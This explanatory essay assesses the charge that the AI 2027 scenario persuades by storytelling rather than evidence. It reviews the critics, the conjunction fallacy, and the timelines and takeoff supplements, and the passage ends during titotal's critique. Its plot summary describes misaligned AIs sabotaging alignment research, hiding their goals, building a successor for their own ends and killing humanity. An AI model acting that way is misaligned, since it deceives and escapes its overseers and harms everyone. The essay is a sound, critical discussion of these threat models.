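# The objection that AI 2027 persuades by science fiction rather than evidence

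## What AI 2027 is and who called it fiction

AI 2027 is a month-by-month account of how artificial intelligence might overtake human beings within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on 3 April 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the researchers Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe it as a scenario, a detailed account of one way the future could go, told as a sequence of events. A forecast, by contrast, states how likely an event is, or when it is likely to happen. *AI 2027* includes both, with the story first and five research documents supporting it.

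Almost a million people visited the site in its first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027. Critics soon objected that it persuaded readers through storytelling rather than evidence.

### The story

The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company representing whichever firm leads the field. Its rivals trail by three to nine months. In mid-2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, go on sale as personal assistants and get many requests wrong. By the end of that year OpenBrain has Agent-1, which is good at many things and best at helping with AI research. The rest of the plot depends on this, because each Agent helps build the next. By early 2026 OpenBrain's software research runs 1.5 times as fast as human staff alone could manage, as Lifland recalled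 in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and trains continuously. China steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and closes much of the gap. Agent-3 follows in March. It is a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. It thinks in "neuralese", streams of internal numbers instead of English sentences its makers could read. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed. By then the AIs are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend.

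OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research meant to keep AI under control. Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to carry on, and the story splits into different versions at that vote.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, a superintelligence much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, to serve Agent-4's own ends. Through 2028 and 2029, robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China make peace by merging their AIs, without knowing that both are misaligned. In 2030 the merged AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

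In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain accepts a few months' delay and goes back to AIs that reason in readable English. Its next systems turn out to be aligned, though nobody has had time to be sure. Even in this ending, as Alexander summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch, an arrangement he calls "technofeudalism".

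### How the authors made it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and wrote it again. They finished the race ending first and say they were not aiming at any particular outcome. They added the slowdown branch later to show a more hopeful way out from roughly the same premises. Lifland told Filan that they tried for some time to write a version in which the world stopped AI development for longer than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

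About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027. In these four-hour role-playing games, eight to fourteen people act out the arrival of advanced AI. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after a US company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the games start there because it is the last moment in the story "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Games have ended in many different ways, a few of them in a third world war. The extinction of humanity in the scenario comes well after April 2027, and so well after the last point that *About Us* describes as close to a robust prediction.

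More than a hundred people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and AI engineering. The acknowledgements list Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Gary Marcus, who later became the scenario's best-known critic. Marcus says he saw only a small piece of it.

Alexander joined late, as a volunteer, to make the scenario readable. The authors wrote that "the fun parts of the story are his" and the boring parts theirs. Lifland says that Alexander spent far less time on the project than anyone else but was probably a very large contributor to its success, having rewritten several drafts, including the last. On this account, the predictions came first and the thriller prose came later. This counts against the idea that the authors invented events to suit a plot, but it is also a concession that a good part of the scenario's reach came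 from the writing.

The research documents, which the authors call supplements, sit on AI Futures Project's *Research* page. There are five:

- The compute forecast estimates how many AI chips the leading company will have, and how many AI research assistants it could run on them, by 2027.
- The timelines forecast estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive.
- The takeoff forecast covers the passage from superhuman coder to superintelligence, and argues that about one year is plausible.
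- The AI goals forecast goes through the goals that such systems might end up with.
- The security forecast deals with the theft of model weights and the leaking of research secrets.

AI 2027's supporting forecasts shaped the story to different degrees. Dean had most of the compute numbers ready early, and the team used them directly in the scenario. For AI goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and generally put the one it thought most likely into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story to 2028 or halving its speed would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland says they did influence the spacing of the milestones, but he told Filan that they otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. The team did not run a model, get "2027" and then write the scenario from it.

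### What "2027" meant

The title misled many people about what the authors believed. A forecaster who is unsure of a date spreads probability over many years. The mode is the single most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when the spread has a long tail on one side, as it does here, because advanced AI can come only a little sooner than 2027 but could come decades later.

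A story that takes the likeliest turn at every step gives the most likely year for human-level AI, but the median falls later. The AI 2027 team illustrates this with three events that would slow AI down. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening. The story leaves out all three because each one probably will not happen, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed to two prediction markets that showed the same pattern that spring. Their forecasts for human-level AI peaked around the end of 2027 and had their midpoint in 2031.

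At publication, the AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human experts across intellectual work. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing began. Alexander said at the launch that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible.

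That was candid, but it was on Alexander's blog. The scenario's own front page had no note separating the modal year from the medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The authors say, fairly, that they had stressed their uncertainty several times in the scenario, but they caused some of the confusion themselves. They admit that they had not reported the medians very prominently, and Kokotajlo had told the New York Times at the launch that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

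### Who called it fiction

AI 2027 was called science fiction in its first week, in what was close to a compliment. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, visited the authors and described their work as "rigorously researched science fiction" that used their best guesses as plot points. He thought the exercise worth doing, but he doubted that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence needs, and he worried that a dramatic story could crowd out duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well. His column, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), also carried the first prominent dismissal. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research laboratory in Seattle, had reviewed the report and said that it "doesn't seem to be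 grounded in scientific evidence", though he did not call it fiction.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of current AI methods, made the fullest case in May 2025. "It's a work of fiction, not a work of science", he wrote in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, and he argued that narrative technique was "really carrying the weight". With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he pointed to specific devices. Agent-2 gets smarter "every day", but the text never fully explains how. When Agent-3 appears, the text moves from engineering to politics, and the reader learns about the system secondhand, through a briefing of the President. The language shifts from neutral to emotional. Marcus also argued that the whole chain of events has almost no chance of happening, and complained that such stories are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

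People who repeat Marcus's verdict tend to leave out that he mostly saluted the authors' intention and called the timelines supplement "thoughtful", with a decent argument that superhuman coding might arrive by 2027. He complained that the story claims far more than that supplement supports. He repeated the "work of fiction" line in November 2025, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, after Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat behind the story. A Guardian report, which the Irish Examiner reprinted in January 2026 as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, also included the phrase.

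In July 2025, Massimo Canducci described AI 2027 as "speculative fiction" that is "dressed up as rigorous analysis" in Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*. On 5 September, the linguist Emily Bender (2025) compared it to stories that fans write about other people's characters, in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*. She argued that the scenario makes sense only to readers who already know an imagined world that Nick Bostrom and like-minded thinkers built. She objected to "disguised fan fiction, masquerading as science", polished up to influence policymakers, but not to fan fiction itself.

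An essay from August 2025 instead read the scenario as a funding pitch. Its writer argued that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and could justify the spending only if something like the OpenBrain story came true. The writer suggested that Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he thought it reckless, still saw the world as the company did, but did not accuse him of promoting OpenAI on purpose. That may be right, but explaining why a belief is attractive does not show whether it is true, as the writer granted.

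Milder readers also described AI 2027 as fiction but drew different conclusions. Inference Magazine's 2025 review, *AI 2027*, said the text could be read as a scenario forecast or as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI labs, and recommended both readings. The reviewer expected very capable coding agents soon but found that the story read like a "backwards rationalisation" of how runaway progress could happen. In the New England Skeptical Society's *The AI 2027 Scenario*, published in January 2026, the neurologist Steven Novella called the story "a sci-fi worst-case scenario" and unlikely as told, but found its basic elements individually plausible. He responded to criticism of its dates by suggesting that readers add twenty years and asking whether that made anyone feel much better.

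### Three complaints under one name

People who call AI 2027 "science fiction" can mean that its subject sounds like it, with robot factories, machines that plot, and the end of humanity. Novella's phrase has this meaning, as does Marcus's comparison of neuralese to the "positronic brain" of Star Trek. This is a weak objection. Roose noted that many AI predictions that once seemed crazy have come true, and Novella did not treat the resemblance as a reason for disbelief. Marcus's jibe is also weak, since "neuralese" has a plain enough meaning even if one doubts that it will arrive on schedule.

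A separate complaint is that AI 2027's characters, suspense and climax may move readers further than the reasons given would. Marcus's list of literary devices and Roose's worry about boring outcomes are part of this complaint. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic whom the Inference Magazine reviewer quotes, accused AI 2027 of "burying critical assumptions" while making frightening outcomes look unavoidable. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a narrative is not itself evidence, because someone can always write another with a different ending. AI 2027 itself includes a second ending that follows from nearly the same premises. Its authors say they chose this form partly because people will read a story to the end.

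The most serious complaint is that AI 2027 presents fiction as research. Bender and Canducci say so outright. Marcus says that the text, with its interactive graphs and many citations, is "crafted to look like science", and Farhadi's remark about missing evidence makes much the same point. The funding-pitch essay adds a motive for presenting fiction this way. Alexander replied in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed the supplements, which he said turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Bender's newsletter does not discuss the supplements, but Marcus read the one on timelines, and other critics, chief among them the pseudonymous writer titotal, examined its model in detail. The complaint largely fails if the supplements are sound, even if the main text reads like a thriller. If they are not, the graphs and citations make the problem worse by giving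 the story unearned authority.

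## Whether a vivid story misleads about probability

AI 2027 reminded Marcus of Linda the bank teller, the subject of a famous experiment on how people judge probability. He wrote that people love vivid scenarios but are not so good at working out how likely they are. His objection depends on the claims that detail makes a story less likely and that it makes readers believe the story more.

### Detail and belief

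Two events can happen together only if each happens, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any events A and B. AI 2027 adds a theft, a leaked memo and a committee vote to the arrival of superhuman AI, and each addition makes the whole story less likely than the arrival alone.

The classic psychological evidence that detail can make a story seem more probable is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events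 alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

The fallacy proved hard to remove. Tversky and Kahneman reworded the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent of a new group still rated the combination as more probable. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake even when the two options appeared together.

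Tversky and Kahneman also tested stories about the future, which are closer to AI 2027. In April 1982 they asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in 1983, and another group how likely it was that a California earthquake would cause such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. The other group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with the same break at 0.47 percent.

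Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. A reader of AI 2027 could make the same mistake. Superintelligence seems a natural next step once a company has 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, and the reader can easily forget to discount for the chance that no company gets that far.

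Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that using them as the main way to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, passed this lesson on in *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument over AI 2027 later took place. He invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

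The strength of the effect depends on how the question is worded. According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent of respondents gave the combination the higher number. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25 percent did. Alexander's "80th percentile" remark encourages readers to think in frequencies.

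The Istanbul result also has a more charitable reading. No forecaster there saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. At least one group was wrong, but the estimates do not show which. The Polish story may have inflated the estimates, or the forecasters who saw the bare question may not have thought of Poland and so estimated too low. Tversky and Kahneman described the earthquake in the flood question as a "reminder" that such a flood could happen. AI 2027's defenders can likewise argue that most people had never pictured a route to superhuman AI within a few years, and that a reader who raises their estimate after seeing one may be correcting an estimate that was too low for that reason.

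The experiments show that intelligent people, including professional forecasters, are susceptible to this effect, but not how strongly it influenced AI 2027's readers. To measure that, a researcher would have to give some people the story and others a bare list of its claims, then ask everyone how likely superhuman AI is by the end of 2027.

### The chain of long shots

Marcus tried to estimate how unlikely the story is. He called it "a house of improbable longshots" and assumed, for the sake of argument, that it depends on eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was "vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid".

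The result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure, which Marcus did not argue for beyond calling it generous. He named some of the long shots, such as making AI agents reliable and converting car factories to build robots at scale, but did not estimate any of them separately. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the product is 0.4 percent. At 80 percent it is 17 percent, and at 90 percent it is 43 percent. The same method can also make catastrophe look likely. Someone could list eight independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, give each a 20 percent chance, and conclude that humanity has only a 17 percent chance of avoiding them all.

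Marcus assumed independence "for simplicity", but the steps in AI 2027 are far from independent, because each Agent helps build the next. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Lifland told Filan why he expects these chances to rise together. If AI automates all coding within a year, doing so probably took relatively little computing power and few new ideas, which suggests that the remaining steps to superintelligence will take less too.

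An invented example shows how much correlation between the steps matters. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that more computing power readily speeds up AI research. If it does, each of the eight steps has an 80 percent chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 5 percent chance. The probability that all eight happen is then about 5 percent. But the average chance of a single step is 27.5 percent, and multiplying eight of those together gives 0.003 percent, which is about 1,500 times too low. Correlation matters less for the political parts of the plot, because fast progress in AI research does not make a committee much more likely to vote one way, or two rival powers more likely to merge their AIs.

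Marcus was also inconsistent about delay. He wrote that if AI agents that are great at research do not arrive by the end of 2025, "everything in the rest of the essay gets ...". But his multiplication treats a late step the same as one that never happens. If superintelligence arrived in 2031, the story's dates would be wrong, but its warning would be just as relevant. Marcus did add that some steps, such as AIs escaping human control altogether, might never happen. That would be a refutation, but it requires an argument about the particular step, which multiplying eight assumed numbers does not provide.

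The story in AI 2027 will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, and its authors agree. Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the front page that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AIs end up with in the plot. By the conjunction rule, the full story cannot be more likely than that, even if everything else in it were certain. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, and said that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

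The broader claim, that AI will surpass human experts within a few years, can come true without a theft by China, without neuralese and with several companies tied for the lead. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host Patel (2026) gave two researchers' odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the odds above 50 percent, and even Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put them at about 20 percent. These are personal judgements, made more than a year and a half after the story came out, but both are far above 4 in 100 billion. Marcus's own view of the broader claim was less extreme than his calculation. In the same essay, he highly doubted that artificial general intelligence would arrive in three years, but said he could not "absolutely promise" that it would not arrive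 in ten. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) still counted the extinction ending among "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies".

Tversky and Kahneman also worried that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem likelier than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. This applies to both sides of the argument. A reader who judges superhuman AI by this one plot may overlook other routes to it, and may also overlook the ways progress could stall, since the story includes hardly any of them. Lifland acknowledged that always choosing the most likely next event leaves out too many drastic events. He thought the team should probably have included more, although each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

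Lifland mainly defends the detail as useful. He told Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work through how events might unfold and offer specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about inflation forecasts. A range of 6 to 9 percent may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. This is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but it also means that readers should not take the whole plot as a forecast. The front page made that mistake more likely by calling the scenario "our best guess".

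### Missing mechanisms

Even if readers judge the odds sensibly, they need some reason to think the steps could happen at all, and Marcus found none. He complained that the story presents five increasingly capable AI systems without explaining how anyone could build them. In January 2027, Agent-2 learns continuously, which would solve an old and difficult problem in machine learning. Agent-3 arrives only a few months later, after two more breakthroughs. By comparison, Marcus noted in May 2025 that OpenAI had already spent more than two years on GPT-5 and still had not released it. Agent-4 makes "substantial algorithmic strides", which the story never describes.

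Marcus's most specific objection was about synthetic data, the AI-generated examples that Agent-2 trains on to improve. He accepted that such data had worked well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody can check an AI's account of what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, or of what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. He pointed out that developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for close to a decade without solving their problem.

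The best reply is that a forecaster can predict a level of performance without knowing the inventions that will produce it. If AIs have been completing steadily longer tasks for years, a forecaster can extend the trend without describing next year's model, and the timelines supplement does roughly this. Kokotajlo also had a rough mechanism in mind. Lifland told Filan that in 2024 Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks that require them to notice and correct their own mistakes. Kokotajlo also thought that companies had done little training on such tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough.

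The order of events in the story also weakens the objection about data, because the first skill the scenario requires is coding, where checking is easiest and where Marcus himself accepted that synthetic data had worked. His objection has more force later, when the AI must move from writing code to directing research and then to outdoing people at everything. He is right that no one has fully explained how this part of the story would happen. Much of it depends on research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Lifland said that the speed at which AIs improve at this is the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion, and that it "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why progress might be slower beyond the human level than up to it, including a shortage of suitable training data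 and AIs' uneven mix of brilliant and foolish abilities.

A similar complaint concerns the ending. Kaveh (2026), a physicist who also writes hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, had always assumed that superintelligence was possible. But in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he complained that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then "wrap up the omnicide part in two or three vague paragraphs". He argued that they treat the world as a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win. In his view, moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is. He also thought it impossible to prepare a coordinated attack across the world without anyone noticing.

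AI 2027 answers the point about hauling better than the point about secrecy. In the race ending, the AI spends two years directing a build-up that both governments want, in special zones where robots may do as they like. People do the building until there are enough robots to take over the work. The AI hides its intentions and the weapon, but the industry is in plain view. Lifland told Filan that the AI waits because it wants to be extremely confident that it can survive without humans. He conceded, however, that the doubling time of a robot economy is hard to predict, and that the team did not think much about the exact timing of the takeover.

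Kaveh also asked why a superintelligence would bother to kill everyone, and on this Lifland's view is closer to Kaveh's than to the scenario's. Lifland said that keeping humans alive would slow the AIs' industry only a little, and that the AIs might do it out of very slight concern for people. But he puts the point of no return in late 2027, when the AIs gain effective control, more than two years before anyone dies in the scenario. If Kaveh is right, the extinction is poorly supported, but humans could still lose control of their future.

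### Storytelling as a symmetric weapon

Some readers who accept that superhuman AI could come soon still object to using a thriller to argue the point. They call storytelling a symmetric weapon, meaning that it works as well for false claims as for true ones. The term goes back to a 2017 essay by Scott Alexander, who in 2025 rewrote AI 2027 to make it more gripping. In the essay, he listed narrative as a symmetric weapon and contrasted it with logical debate, which he thought gives an advantage to whoever is right.

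In a LessWrong argument about titotal's critique of the timelines model, one commenter treated emotionally gripping storytelling as a symmetric weapon and therefore suspect by default. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, defended AI 2027, saying it had gone through the most intense review he had seen for any big writing project, with dozens of people raising technical disagreements over many drafts before any publicity began. The commenter granted that AI 2027 used such storytelling less crudely than most media do, but added that restraint can be persuasive when the aim is to influence elites.

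Habryka's defence is good as far as the story's content goes. Review can remove mistakes, and it gives people who know about it some reason to trust the result. But it does not change the source of the story's emotional force. Lifland told Filan that the team hoped to reach a wide audience, and that the subject "feels more pressing or real" as a scenario than as an abstract argument. The evidence is the same in both forms, so the extra feeling is not evidence that the claim is true. At most it leads readers to look at the evidence, and many of AI 2027's readers never opened the supplements.

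A story can also leave people with a lesson that its authors did not intend. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique posted on LessWrong, quotes an interview in which Vance said he did not know whether the United States might pause AI development. He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The critique concludes that if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. One interview is not enough to tell whether the story changed Vance's views, and he may have held this one already. But hawks could easily argue against a pause by citing a plot in which China steals the leading model and stays only months behind. Marcus had warned in 2025 that such scenarios feed the worst fears of hawks in both countries and so speed up the race that their authors want to slow.

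In June 2026, Kokotajlo answered the science fiction charge by saying that sounding like science fiction does not make an event unlikely. That is correct, but it does not answer those who object to the storytelling, because they claim only that a story being gripping is no reason to believe it.

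## Whether the timelines and takeoff supplements support the story

Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten that the supplements make AI 2027 a "research-backed debate contribution", a claim that depends largely on the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Marcus replied that the timelines forecast shows at most that superhuman coding could come in 2027, not that it will. He also pointed out that only one of its three forecasts gave superhuman coding even a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

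Lifland and Jurkovic would mostly accept this. *Timelines Forecast* (2025) claims only "a substantial chance" of a superhuman coder by 2027. The dispute is over whether their model is good evidence even for that claim, and whether superintelligence would follow about a year later.

### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic define the superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. They use two methods to estimate when it will arrive.

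The simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AIs. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 80 percent success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months for the next doubling.

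They then had to guess whether later doublings would take as long. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that they would, a 45 percent chance that each would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and a 10 percent chance that each would take 10 percent more. If doublings get shorter, the time needed for n of them is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. Lifland's was ten years of work, or 20,000 hours. He thought six months would be enough on real engineering tasks timed against the best people, but wanted a much longer horizon on METR's tasks. Counting from March 2025, and before allowing for any help that AI gives to AI research, the results are:

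| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | about 10 | 29 months (August 2027) | 45 months (December 2028) |
| 10 work-years | about 16 | 37 months (April 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
| Infinite | no limit | 45 months (December 2028) | never |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is eighty times Jurkovic's, but it adds only eight months to the forecast if the doubling time keeps shrinking, compared with 28 months if it stays constant. The shape of the curve therefore matters far more than the choice of threshold.

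All of these dates are later than March 2027, when the coder appears in the story. The full model gets closer by assuming that AI increasingly speeds up the research that improves it. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. The model also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. It runs thousands of times, drawing each uncertain number from a range, and Lifland's median date was August 2027.

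Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR has given to humans and AIs. The forecasters estimate when an AI will do about as well as the best human on five of those tasks. They list what it would still lack as an engineer at an AI company, and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for handling long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests and 6.9 for speed and cost. He allowed 5.5 months for anything he had overlooked. Two smaller gaps bring his total to about 42 months.

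FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement, made its own estimates, which add up to about 75 months. The biggest disagreement was over working without ready-made tests, a gap its forecasters estimated at 18 months. Lifland had reached his range for that gap by asking the chatbot o3-mini to combine several rough guesses and deciding that the answer seemed about right.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job needs, so forecasters keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. One reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general intelligence than these tasks are. The timelines supplement partly answers the objection by allowing extra time for overlooked gaps, but nobody has a good way of choosing how much. FutureSearch's forecasters allowed nearly 15 months.

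The second method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Allowing for events outside the models moved them to 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch's forecasters explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and the leading companies might stumble or have other priorities. These forecasters, who worked on the supplement, therefore had a median six years later than the story's date.

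### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and forecasts how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. For each step, it estimates how many years human researchers would need without AI help or any increase in the computing power used for training. It then estimates how much the AIs available at that point would speed up the work.

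| Milestone | Research speed compared with humans alone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

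A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher at the company, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the median one. Human researchers would need 19 years to advance from the first AI to the second. If research speed rises from 25 to 250 times the human rate along the way, the same work takes about 0.3 years. The whole takeoff fits more than a century of human research into 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

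The takeoff supplement calculates the 19 years by assuming that it takes about ten years' worth of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to reach the superhuman researcher. That second step increases total research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total must grow by half two more times, to 33.75 years, which adds almost 19. If the second step took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60.

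The speedup estimates have less evidence behind them. Alexander describes part of their basis as "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities". For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways that abundant coding labour would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and guessed a speedup for each. Multiplying these gave 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 and called "just a guess". The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They rejected that figure because it felt too high, and noted that this counted against their figure for the coder too.

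The takeoff supplement also estimates the 25 for the superhuman researcher in two other ways, which give 26 and 24. One uses informal polls about how much researchers would slow down with less computing power, including a Slack poll of six people. The other uses an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Both estimates multiply by 2.5 for having every AI match the company's best researcher, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The supplement's authors got the 2.5 by asking eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The jump from 25 to 250 is also based on those eight people's answers, and the 2,000 is extrapolated from that jump.

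Forecasters disagree more deeply about how quickly research returns diminish. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central figures imply that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of the AIs' research labour about four times. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model influenced theirs, put the number at two in 2022 and later at 1.2. As AIs take over the work, progress accelerates if the number is above one and slows if it is below. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett thought it was probably near or below one, because AI research also needs computing power and data for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that such estimates measure how much cheaper old abilities have become, and miss abilities that older methods could never have reached. Magnus Carlsen, they wrote, could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess engines. That is a reason to raise Davidson's number,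 but not by any particular amount.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published the most detailed examination of the timelines model, going through its roughly 300 lines of code and calling the model "bad". He objected most to the accelerating curve, which becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts, because that time depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction with each doubling. A Reddit user had started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

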